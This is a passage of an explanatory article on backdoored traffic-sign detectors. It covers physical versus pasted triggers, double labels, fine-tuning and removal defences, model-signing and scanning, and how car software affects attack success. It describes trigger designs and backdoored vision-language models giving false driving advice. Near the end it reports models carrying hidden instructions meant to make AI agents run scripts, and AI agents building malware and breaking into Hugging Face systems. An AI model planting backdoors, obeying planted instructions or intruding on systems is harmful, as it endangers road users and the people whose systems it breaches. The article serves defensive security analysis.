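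A car that rejects a suspicious image still hasn't identified the sign. *ODPure* (2026) tries to remove the trigger's effect from the image first, so that the detector can still use it. The paper calls this the first defence of its kind for detectors, but the 2025 survey already describes methods that cut out or paint over suspected trigger regions, and reports that they work against patches.

### Can anyone be sure that a backdoor is gone?

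Repairing detectors has received less attention than finding their backdoors. *BadDet+* leaves pruning out of its tests because adapting the existing methods from classifiers to modern detectors would take considerable work. Dunnett and colleagues, who found that standard repairs left most backdoors working, propose a different kind of fine-tuning. They search for changes to clean images that make the detector mislabel or miss an object, then train it to resist them. A detector makes many predictions per image, which can dilute this training, so they concentrate it on the predictions closest to the suspected backdoor. Their method reduced attack success more than the methods borrowed from classifiers did, and it largely preserved accuracy on clean images. The defender needs a small clean dataset but doesn't need to know the attacker's goal.

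The best TrojAI result for sign classifiers came from a team at the research institute SRI International. Their program compares the network's activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 clean reference pictures, and corrects the new activity if it looks wrong. The team trained the program on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. In the contest, it reduced the attack success rate to 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96%. A simple form of pruning left the success rate at 24% and clean accuracy at 71%. The program runs alongside the network and does not remove the backdoor from the network's weights.

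Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. A defender can reduce the threat, but can't be certain that the network is clean. Liu and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning leads to another backdoored network. Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning would help, and enough noise must eventually erase any backdoor, but the customer would then be training the network from scratch, which she had paid someone else to do.

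## Does a real sticker on a real sign work?

Real objects have sometimes set off backdoors on real road signs, but their reliability depends on the detector, how much the attacker varied the trigger during training, and how close the camera is. Even when the trigger works, the detector often keeps the correct label and adds the attacker's label alongside it.

The 2017 results don't settle whether a real sticker on a real sign works, because Gu and colleagues used a physical one only in the photograph of a Post-it on a stop sign. In every other test, they pasted the sticker into image files. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers. It mentions the Post-it photograph only as an example and describes the research on physical backdoors as limited.

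### What changes on the road

A sticker on a sign takes up very few pixels from a distance. To the camera that recorded the Swedish signs, a Post-it on a stop sign would be about two pixels wide at 60 metres, four at 30 metres and eight at 15 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h gets from 60 metres to 15 in just over three seconds. A sharper camera would pick up both the sticker and the sign from further away, so there would still be a stretch of road where the detector can recognise the sign but the sticker is barely visible. In the 2017 detector, each position in the last convolutional layer's map corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels of the input, so a 4-by-4-pixel sticker fills a sixteenth of that area.

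Tests can omit this stretch of road. In *BadDet+*, another paper by Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, the pasted trigger was a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side, and the researchers skipped any object so small that the trigger would have been less than four pixels wide. Their success rates for pasted triggers therefore don't cover signs less than about 40 pixels across.

The viewing angle also changes how the sticker looks. A sign turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide as it does from the front, and so does its sticker. Gu and colleagues could not tilt their pasted stickers to match the signs, so their training images did not include this distortion. Sunlight, shade and camera settings change the sticker's colour, and movement blurs its edges.

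Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, measured several of these effects separately. They used people instead of signs, training a YOLOv5 detector to overlook anyone with a particular picture of a face on their clothing. When they pasted the picture at the same pixel size in every training image, the attack succeeded between 31% and 50% of the time, depending on the size chosen. When they scaled the picture to the person, as Gu and colleagues had scaled their stickers to the signs, it succeeded 86% of the time.

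The researchers then degraded the test images. Moderate motion blur lowered success only from 79% to 76%, but heavier blur cut it to 21% and then 10%. Simulated rain lowered it from 74% to 69%. Success fell to 25% when they reduced colour saturation to a fifth of its original level, and to 16% when they raised it by a fifth. A yellow sticker might be similarly sensitive to the light, although nobody has measured this for the 2017 detectors.

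To vary distance and angle, Qian and colleagues built a virtual world in which a computer-generated person wore the picture on a T-shirt. They compared an ordinary backdoored detector with one they had trained on scaled triggers and deliberately difficult distortions. The table shows how often each detector missed the wearer, in per cent.

| Condition | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained on varied triggers |
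|---|---|---|
| 2 metres away | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| 7 metres away | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| 12 metres away | 12.5 | 79.2 |
| Facing the camera | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Turned 30 degrees | 20.8 | 75.0 |
| Turned 60 degrees | 4.2 | 29.2 |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so each probably comes from only 24 images, but the differences are still too large to be chance. An ordinary backdoor that works nearly every time at two metres can fail most of the time at seven, even when the trigger is a picture on a shirt, which is much larger than a Post-it.

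Qian and colleagues also printed the T-shirt and filmed someone wearing it in a corridor and on a rooftop. Over nine videos, the ordinary backdoor hid the wearer between 3% and 22% of the time, and the one trained on varied triggers did so between 36% and 78% of the time. A clean detector missed the wearer at most 5% of the time. Even the better backdoor fell far short of its near-perfect results at close range in the virtual world.

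Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, found the same weakness with a different attack. They filmed physical triggers from one to five metres away, at angles from 15 to 165 degrees. Triggers with a fixed pattern became much less effective as the distance and angle changed. A real basketball kept working as a trigger because they had trained the detector on the general look of a basketball instead of one fixed image.

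### Filming real signs from moving cars

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, ran the test that the 2017 work lacked. They put physical triggers on traffic signs and vehicles in real scenes, filmed them from moving cars and flying drones, and ran several types of detector on the videos. They found that the usual method, pasting a digital trigger into the training images, did not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world.

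This is a serious objection to the 2017 result, because Gu and colleagues used that method, and it also applies to much of the later work. *BadDet*, the 2022 paper by Chan, Dong and colleagues, states that its attacks can carry over to the physical world, but its experiments used only image files.

Doan and colleagues note that digital poisoning does work on classifiers. One likely reason for the difference is that the object fills a classifier's picture, so the trigger is fairly large and varies little in size, while in a detector's picture it can be any size. A detector also makes many overlapping predictions for each sign, and the trigger has to change all the important ones.

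To solve this problem for the attacker, the team designed a training method for detectors called MORPHING. It adds objects with triggers to the training scenes, using pictures of physical triggers. They describe it as remarkably successful on real objects. It still worked when the poisoned training images had correct labels, or when the trigger in them was invisible, so a person checking the training data might find nothing wrong. Existing defences worked poorly against it.

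Doan and colleagues' project page shows detectors misclassifying several kinds of real sign, including stop, give-way and 80 km/h signs, as a 110 km/h speed limit. The stop-sign case is the 2017 error, shown on a real road. In other videos, the team made the detector miss stop and give-way signs entirely. These demonstrations show that the errors can happen in moving footage, but not how often they do.

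### Can the Post-it photograph and the videos both be right?

The photograph and the videos are consistent with each other, because an attack can work in one picture and still be ineffective over a whole drive. Gu and colleagues presumably stood close enough to the sign for the note to show clearly. Doan and colleagues filmed signs as the camera moved, so their results include distances and angles at which a trigger is hard to see. The ordinary backdoor that Qian and colleagues tested would have seemed very effective in a single picture taken at two metres.

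The New York group also scaled the sticker to each sign, so the detector learned it at many sizes, which avoided one of the mistakes that weaken a physical trigger. A Post-it is flat, square and evenly coloured, about as close as a real object can get to a pasted square. Switching from a pasted image to a real object should therefore weaken it less than it would a printed face on a creased T-shirt.

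"Not effective" is a judgement about reliability, and it depends on the detector and on how researchers count successes. When Dunnett and colleagues later repeated the comparison on real signs, digital poisoning did much better than Doan and colleagues had found.

### One sign with two labels

The usual attack success rate counts an attack as successful even when the detector labels the same sign both "speed limit" and "stop", because the attacker's class is present. Dunnett and colleagues argue that such rates overstate what the attacks achieve. They add the true detection rate, which is the share of triggered objects for which the detector still reports the original class.

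They reran the misclassification attack from *BadDet* on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects. With Faster R-CNN, the attack success rate was 99.48%, but the detector still found the true class for 44.74% of the triggered objects, so at least 44.2% of the objects had both labels. The wrong label replaced the right one on only about 55% of objects, much less often than the success rate implies. The other two detectors, DINO and FCOS, still found the true class for 58% and 76% of the objects.

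Faster R-CNN produces double detections because it classifies hundreds of proposed boxes separately, and several can overlap the same sign. During training, it matches more than one box to each object. According to Dunnett and colleagues, this spreads the pressure to drop the true label over many boxes, so some of them keep it. They think detectors that match only one box to each object should drop the true label more readily, and they include DINO and YOLOv5 in this group. Their road-sign results fit this explanation, but their COCO results don't, since DINO kept the true label more often than Faster R-CNN there.

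Poisoning more images doesn't reliably stop a detector from also giving the sign its true label. Even when Dunnett and colleagues poisoned all the images they could, Faster R-CNN and FCOS still gave some signs both labels. Their own attack, BadDet+, adds a penalty during training whenever the detector confidently gives a triggered object its true class. This lowered the true detection rate on COCO with Faster R-CNN to 3.18%, with an attack success rate of 99.45%. An attacker can add this penalty only by controlling the training, as in both of the 2017 scenarios, and not just by slipping bad images into a dataset.

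Dunnett and colleagues' true detection rate counts any surviving box that overlaps the object well enough, with no minimum for the detector's confidence. Some of these boxes may be so uncertain that a car's software would ignore them.

Chan and colleagues had partly checked for this problem by also scoring their triggered images against the true labels. They used average precision, a measure that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false boxes. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, this score fell from 36.1 on clean images to 5.3, so the true labels had mostly gone or become very uncertain. On VOC2007, a smaller set of photographs, it fell from 67.2 to 29.1, so many correct detections remained. The number of double detections seems to depend on how the attack is set up and tested. Chan and colleagues' 2022 experiment put a fixed-size trigger on every eligible object at once, while Dunnett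 and colleagues scaled the trigger and tested one object at a time.

### Do the 2017 figures rule this out?

Gu and colleagues report that the detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, but not how many of those signs it also detected as stop signs. They used Faster R-CNN, one of the two designs in which such double detections are hardest to avoid.

The account of the Post-it photograph has the same gap. Gu and colleagues mention only the speed-limit label, but the detector may also have drawn a stop-sign box on the same sign. Within one box, the class probabilities add up to 100%, so a box that is 95% "speed limit" can be at most 5% "stop", but a second box has its own probabilities. The py-faster-rcnn software, which Gu and colleagues used for their released code, normally removes overlapping boxes separately for each class, so a confident speed-limit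 box doesn't delete a stop-sign box underneath it.

The random-target result is better evidence that the true label can disappear, because that detector labelled only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. If any correct box on a sign counted, double detections must have been rare, but if only the most confident box counted, the score could have missed a weaker correct box. Rerunning the released detectors and listing every box on each stickered stop sign would settle the question.

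### Real signs, counted both ways

In their own test of physical triggers, Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on Mapillary's traffic-sign dataset, with a blue square pasted onto some of the signs. They tested the detectors on more Mapillary images with pasted squares, and then on pictures Doan and colleagues had collected of real signs with physical triggers. They compared BadDet's plain digital poisoning with MORPHING and their own BadDet+.

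The table shows results on the real signs, averaged over three arrangements of the trigger (high on the sign, low on it, or both). The first figure in each cell is the percentage of signs to which the detector gave the attacker's label, and the second is the percentage to which it gave the true label.

| Detector | BadDet | MORPHING | BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1 / 99.0 | 75.7 / 84.0 | 89.8 / 26.8 |
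| FCOS | 79.8 / 81.2 | 76.7 / 82.7 | 85.2 / 44.4 |
| DINO | 79.8 / 22.2 | 42.1 / 34.3 | 81.5 / 18.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1 / 21.8 | 73.7 / 30.1 | 67.7 / 30.9 |

Plain digital poisoning of Faster R-CNN scores highest in the table by the usual measure, at 94.1%. But the detector also kept the true label on 99.0% of the signs, so the wrong label replaced the right one on at most 1% of them. This attack would hardly affect a driver-assistance system that acted on any stop sign it detected.

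The 94.1% may also include errors that the blue square didn't cause. Dunnett and colleagues don't report how often the detector gave the attacker's label to the same real signs without the square. The detector's average precision on clean Mapillary images was 6.6 points below that of a clean detector, a larger drop than BadDet caused in the other three designs. It may also have been adding false boxes to ordinary signs.

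With YOLOv5, plain digital poisoning looks much more dangerous. The detector gave the attacker's label to 82.1% of the real signs and still gave the correct label to only 21.8%, so the attacker's label replaced the correct one on at least 60% of them, compared with at least 57% for DINO. These results are hard to reconcile with the general finding of Doan and colleagues that digital poisoning is ineffective against detectors on the road. MORPHING, which they developed to overcome that problem, usually did worse than BadDet in the rerun.

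The disagreement could come from differences in the training data, the share of poisoned images or the way successes were counted. A third team would have to run both methods under the same conditions to resolve it. The evidence so far seems too weak to conclude that pasted triggers either work or fail on the road. With Faster R-CNN, the design used in 2017, both sets of results suggest that digital poisoning alone rarely makes the true label of a real sign disappear.

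The attacks were weaker with physical triggers than with pasted ones, although the success rates don't always show it. On Faster R-CNN, BadDet+ left the true label on 4% of signs with pasted squares and 27% of real signs with physical triggers. On FCOS, the figure rose from 7% to 44%. Dunnett and colleagues also trained detectors to miss triggered signs entirely. On Faster R-CNN, this version of BadDet+ succeeded on 95% of signs with pasted squares and 62% of real signs. On YOLOv5, the success rate fell from 93% to 66%.

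These tests on real signs used a blue square because the signs in the collection had blue squares on them. In tests with pasted squares, yellow worked slightly better than blue, even though yellow is more likely to blend in with the signs. FCOS gave the attacker's label to 97.5% of signs with a yellow square and 93.1% of those with a blue one. So there is no obvious reason to expect a yellow Post-it to do worse than a blue one, but the only evidence for yellow paper on a real sign is still the 2017 photograph.

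### Fine-tuning and the wrong label

The same papers also tested whether these backdoors survive further training. Chan and colleagues trained detectors on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuned them on clean images from VOC, which has 20 classes to COCO's 80. Each attack involved the class "person", which is in both datasets. The table gives the attack success rates for Faster R-CNN, in per cent, on COCO and then on VOC after fine-tuning.

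| What the trigger should do | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Create a person who isn't there | 95.4 | 93.8 |
| Make a real person disappear | 80.0 | 63.0 |
| Turn the object it is on into a person | 62.8 | 18.1 |
| Turn every object in the image into a person | 47.4 | 13.9 |

The stop-sign attack is of the third kind, which lost most of its effect. Chan and colleagues' explanation is that the detector only needs to recognise the trigger to report a person who isn't there, but must also recognise a television to label it as a person. The two datasets define some classes differently, which makes this harder. COCO's "tv" class covers only televisions, while VOC's includes computer monitors and other screens. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label 38% of cars as people, but only 5% of televisions.

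This fits the difference between the US and Swedish results of 2017. It also shows that an attacker's chosen error can partly survive a change of dataset if both datasets contain the target class. The comparison is loose because Chan and colleagues tested everyday objects, and because their developer fine-tuned the existing detector, while the Swedish developer retrained three layers from scratch.

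Less demanding fine-tuning did less damage to the backdoors. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images of the same kinds of sign, repeating each test ten times with different images. Most of the backdoors remained a threat. The main exception was the misclassification attack from *BadDet* on FCOS, after a variant of fine-tuning designed to find more stable weights. In the misclassification tests, BadDet generally survived retraining better than BadDet+, although BadDet+ suppresses the true label better.

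No published test appears to have tried a real sticker on a real sign against a detector retrained for another country. The Swedish result rests entirely on stickers pasted into images. If a physical sticker excites the sticker neurons less than a pasted one, which is likely at a distance, the 10.8-point extra loss would probably shrink further.

### Triggers designed for the real world

Many newer attacks start from the physical object. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, assembled about 11,800 images and video frames in which ordinary T-shirts and hats serve as triggers that make a detector miss the wearer. Faster R-CNN resisted the attack better than YOLO when the attacker could only poison the data, but it was still vulnerable to an attacker who controlled the training. This is another reason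 to distinguish between those two kinds of attacker when applying the 2017 result.

A sticker affects every vehicle with the backdoored detector for as long as it stays up, and anyone can notice it and peel it off. The accuracy figures don't measure these drawbacks. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses fluorescent ink, which is invisible in ordinary light and glows under an ultraviolet lamp. This lets the attacker choose when the trigger appears, without going back to the sign to remove it. The attacker still needs access to the sign beforehand and, as in 2017, full control of the detector's training.

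Yuan and colleagues report that the attack was highly effective in physical tests on several detectors. It could make a detector miss a sign, detect a blank sign as a real one or mistake one sign for another. They varied the surrounding light, the distance and the strength of the lamp in the training images, so the detector learned the mark under many conditions. The mark was larger than a Post-it. On a square sign, it would be a sixth of the sign's width and cover nearly three times the area of a sticker that is a tenth of the sign's width.

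They also attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. The backdoor changed both the model's description of the sign and its advice to the vehicle. When the trigger was meant to hide a sign, the model reported no sign and recommended carrying on. When it was meant to imitate a stop sign, the model recommended stopping immediately. Reasoning about the image therefore doesn't protect these systems, because the attacker can train the model to produce the false conclusion along with the false label.

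In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) attack detection transformers, a newer family of detectors that includes DINO. They point out that earlier attacks on these detectors kept the trigger in a fixed place and made it so faint that a camera might not record it. Their attack uses everyday objects as triggers and allows for changes in size, position and field of view, which defeated the fixed triggers in the earlier tests.

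*CIS-BA* and *Phantom* use the interaction between objects in a scene as the trigger, instead of a single object. Both papers present this as better suited to real scenes than a pasted pattern, and *Phantom* reports that its attack remains effective in physical environments and against existing defences. Such a trigger needs nothing stuck to the sign, so removing stickers would not prevent the attack.

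## Could a backdoored detector reach a car, and would the car run the stop sign?

A backdoored network could reach a developer fairly easily, because few people check where a downloaded model came from. It is much less certain that a misread stop sign would send a car through a junction. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their attack could "potentially" do so, but they tested a detector, not a vehicle.

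### The repositories in 2017 and 2019

An attacker targeting a developer who downloads a network has to get the tampered file onto her computer. Gu and colleagues looked for ways to do this in the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of pre-trained networks for the Caffe software. It listed 44 models, according to the 2019 journal version of their paper. A user started from a wiki page and usually followed a link to a short GitHub page, called a gist, with the model's name, the address of its weights and, ideally, a checksum. The weights were usually on another server because they were too large for GitHub.

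A checksum is a short string computed from all the bytes in a file. If a user computes the checksum of her copy and gets the published value, her copy is almost certainly identical to the file the publisher described. Of the 27 gists the wiki linked to, 20 listed no checksum, so users of those models had no published value to compare against.

The gist for a popular model called Network in Network did list a checksum, but it didn't match the file. The page had 63 stars and 25 comments, and no comment mentioned the mismatch, which is good evidence that users weren't checking. Gu and colleagues suspect that the model's author updated the weights and forgot to update the checksum, so the mismatch is weak evidence that anyone had tampered with the model.

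Caffe also came with a download script that checked the file correctly, but the script failed on 22 of the 27 models. The researchers concluded from this that most people were downloading the files by hand.

Keras, another popular framework, downloaded the weights automatically and included a function meant to check them. The researchers replaced a correct checksum with zeros, and Keras loaded the model anyway. They reported the bug to Keras's developers. A user was even less likely to notice this problem because the code appeared to check the weights for her.

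The 2017 version of the audit didn't cover Keras, and its numbers for Caffe are slightly different: 39 models and 22 gists without a checksum. It also describes an easier attack that the journal version leaves out. The attacker could edit the wiki to add a backdoored model, or change an existing link to point to his own page. Scripts could convert Caffe models for use in six other frameworks, so one tampered model might have spread beyond Caffe.

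An attacker could also break into the server that held the weights, or replace a file while the user downloaded it over an unencrypted connection. Gu and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible, but did not report finding any tampered-with models.

### Checksums and signatures

A checksum shows that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the published value, so it can't expose a network that was already malicious when its author published it. An attacker who uploads a backdoored detector can list that detector's own checksum.

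A matching checksum can even confirm that a file is dangerous. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, compared the checksum of a language model on Ollama, a service for running models locally, with that of a file already known to be malicious. The checksums matched, so the Ollama copy was malicious too. Its page showed 173 downloads.

A digital signature also ties the file to its publisher. The publisher signs the file's checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces both the model and its checksum on a server still can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Gu and colleagues recommended signatures in both versions of their paper and noted that software libraries already had well-understood ways to distribute files securely.

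A general tool for signing models reached version 1.0 in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later use, including when someone builds another model from it. That would cover the developer in the Swedish scenario. They say the tool was needed because the big model-sharing sites gave users no way to confirm that an uploaded model was the one its creators had meant to release, or to trace it back to those creators.

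Publishers have started to sign their models, but users don't necessarily check the signatures. The industry coalition CoSAI approved its guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), in September of that year. The chip company NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up signature checks themselves when they download a model.

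Like a checksum, a verified signature doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes it as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended, which includes the backdoor if the creator is the attacker. In the outsourcing scenario, the dishonest provider could sign his own backdoored detector, and the signature would be valid. Signatures do protect against a third party replacing an honest model, which was the weakness the Caffe and Keras audit exposed.

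Meiklejohn and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that publishers could also prove certain properties of their training data. This might make poisoned images harder to hide, but only if the customer knows which properties to ask for.

### What the scanners look for

Model-sharing sites now scan some uploads, but mostly for harmful code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares five of these sites. Hugging Face, one of the most popular, looks for malware, leaked passwords and keys, and unsafe pickle files, which can run code when opened. It also uses scanners from two security companies. PyTorch Hub can load a model from any public repository and does no automated scanning or integrity checks.

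The sticker backdoor consists of ordinary weights in a detector's ordinary layers, with no harmful code for a malware scanner to find. One of the companies that scan Hugging Face also flags backdoors built into a model's architecture, but the 2017 detectors had the same architecture as a clean one. Finding their backdoor would take the kind of software the TrojAI teams wrote.

Developers also use models that scanners have already flagged. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 flagged models on Hugging Face and found 3,757 of them in the code of open-source projects. They also found another 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones. None of the loading patterns they identified included a check on where the model came from. A flag may mean only that the file format could carry harmful code, not that anyone has tampered with the model.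 But the lack of checking resembles what Gu and colleagues saw with Caffe.

Attackers have uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories there in November 2026 and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two contained a Windows trojan hidden after the end of the weights, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script.

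The scan looked for hidden code and instructions, so five is not an estimate of how many models have backdoors in their weights. Düzgün's tool for cleaning infected files leaves the weights unchanged, so it would not remove a sticker backdoor.

Scanners can miss even harmful code. The security company JFrog found an AI agent uploading models that stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face showed no warning for one of them. The same day, the site disabled all 13 repositories involved.

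In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and obtained credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI later disclosed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. Still, breaking into the server that hosts a model is one of the attacks Gu and colleagues had described, and it is the one against which a publisher's signature would help most.

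None of these incidents involved a traffic-sign detector. They show that people upload malicious models and others download them, but a car company is a harder target than a hobbyist. A company that trains its detector from random starting weights on its own images can't inherit a backdoor from a downloaded network. If a company instead starts from a public image network and retrains every layer, probably only a backdoor designed to withstand fine-tuning would survive. A company would be most exposed if it bought a finished detector from a supplier and checked only its accuracy.

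### What a car would do with the wrong label

Gu and colleagues never observed how a car with the backdoored detector would respond to a stop sign with a Post-it on it. For safety, they made sure no cars were around when they photographed their Post-it, and they removed it afterwards.

The 2017 detector had only three classes, so it could label a sign "speed limit" but not read the limit. A car would need another program for that, and the program would get a picture of a red octagon with the word STOP on it. It might reject the picture or return a number anyway, but the car would be unlikely to speed up because of the label alone. The main danger is that the detector fails to report the stop sign.

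The danger of a missed stop sign depends on how the car uses the detector. In many cars, sign recognition only shows the sign on the dashboard, and the driver can still see the real stop sign because a Post-it hides very little of it. In a car that brakes for stop signs by itself, missing one could be dangerous, especially if the driver has stopped paying attention.

A car can also have other information about the junction:

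- **Earlier frames.** Software can follow a sign from one frame to the next and combine the readings, while the 2017 detector judged each image separately.
- **Memory.** After detecting a sign, the car can store its position and keep acting on it even if the detector later loses it.
- **A map.** If the map lists a stop sign at the junction, the car can stop there whatever the camera reports. This doesn't help with a new or temporary sign that isn't on the map yet.
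- **Other sensors.** Radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser light, can't read a sign, but they can detect a vehicle crossing the junction.

These only help if the software gives them enough weight when they disagree with the camera. A designer might let the camera overrule the map, for example, because maps go out of date when road signs change.

### Tests on commercial cars

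Researchers have tested altered signs on cars that people can buy, but only against systems trained without a backdoor, so the stickers and printed signs were adversarial examples, not triggers.

An early test, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), used printed signs designed to look almost normal to a person. The signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions, although the researchers had no access to the system's internals. This shows that a wrong reading can get through a real car's software. But the car is now old, and the method was tailored to speed-limit signs.

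Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on four commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tried attacks that had worked on academic models, some meant to hide a real sign and others to make a fake one appear. Some attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a particular function of a particular system. But attacks that worked on one system often failed on others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

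The researchers think a major reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected. An attack that hides the sign in most frames can therefore still fail if the car detects it in one of the others.

These low success rates don't mean that a backdoor would fail too. An adversarial sticker often fails on an unfamiliar system because the attacker computed it for a different network, whereas with a backdoor, the attacker trained the network in the car. The car's memory would hinder both attacks. Wang and colleagues did not test the 2017 error, in which the detector mistakes one real sign for another, so their results don't show what a car does when it has a stop sign in memory and then detects a speed limit sign in the same place.

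### How memory changes the odds

A simple calculation shows how much memory can matter. At ten frames per second, the detector gets about 32 chances to recognise a sign while a car at 50 km/h goes from 60 metres away to 15. Let p be the probability that an attack works in any one frame, and assume that the frames are independent. Then

chance of hiding a real sign in all 32 frames = p³²

chance of showing a fake sign in at least one = 1 − (1 − p)³²

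| Success in one frame | Real sign hidden throughout | Fake sign shown at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | 97% |
| 50% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99.9% |

The yellow-square detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. If it recognised the stop sign in the rest, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach would be 0.903³², or about 4%. A 90% success rate on single images can therefore mean a low success rate against a car that stores every detection.

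The real success rate could be much higher. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a detector that misreads a sign in one frame will probably misread it in the next. If the frames were identical, the rate would stay at 90.3%. The detector may also have missed some signs entirely in the remaining 9.7% of cases, which would leave the car with no stop-sign detection to store.

The car's rule for accepting a sign matters even more. Møgelmose and colleagues' system required three consecutive detections. If the car does the same and the frames are independent, isolated correct readings would rarely be enough, and the backdoor would hide the stop sign more than 97% of the time. With the same detector, the backdoor could therefore succeed 4% or 97% of the time, depending on a setting unrelated to the attack.

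Distance helps the car under either rule, because the detector may recognise the stop sign in several consecutive frames before the sticker is large enough in the picture to activate the backdoor. To prevent this, the attacker would need a larger sticker, or a trigger that the detector can recognise from as far away as it can recognise the sign.

### How realistic is the example?

There are good reasons to take the example seriously as a warning about the supply chain. If the supplier is dishonest, signatures, malware scans and accuracy tests on clean images would all miss the backdoor. One successful attack could affect every vehicle that uses the detector. Engineers usually add tracking and memory to deal with accidental errors, which tend to vary from frame to frame. But an attacker can train the detector to make an error that persists across frames, and if he knows how the car combines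 its frames, he can tailor the backdoor to that method.

The example is much weaker as a prediction about cars on the road. The attacker has to get his network into the car, keep the backdoor working through the manufacturer's own training, and make the sticker visible early enough. The car must then rely on the camera's reading, without a map, memory or an attentive driver correcting it. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the misreading and showed that model repositories were poorly protected, but the other steps remain assumptions. Doan and colleagues, and separately Dunnett and colleagues, ran road experiments with backdoors they had planted themselves. Neither group reports finding a backdoor in a car on sale, but their experiments weren't designed to look for one and can't rule it out.

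An attacker may do better by making the detector report a fake stop sign than by hiding a real one. A fake sign is easier to plant if the car remembers signs, because one false detection could be enough, and braking suddenly for it can also cause a crash. This kind of backdoor may also survive further training better, as the trigger that caused false detections of a person did in experiments by Chan and colleagues.
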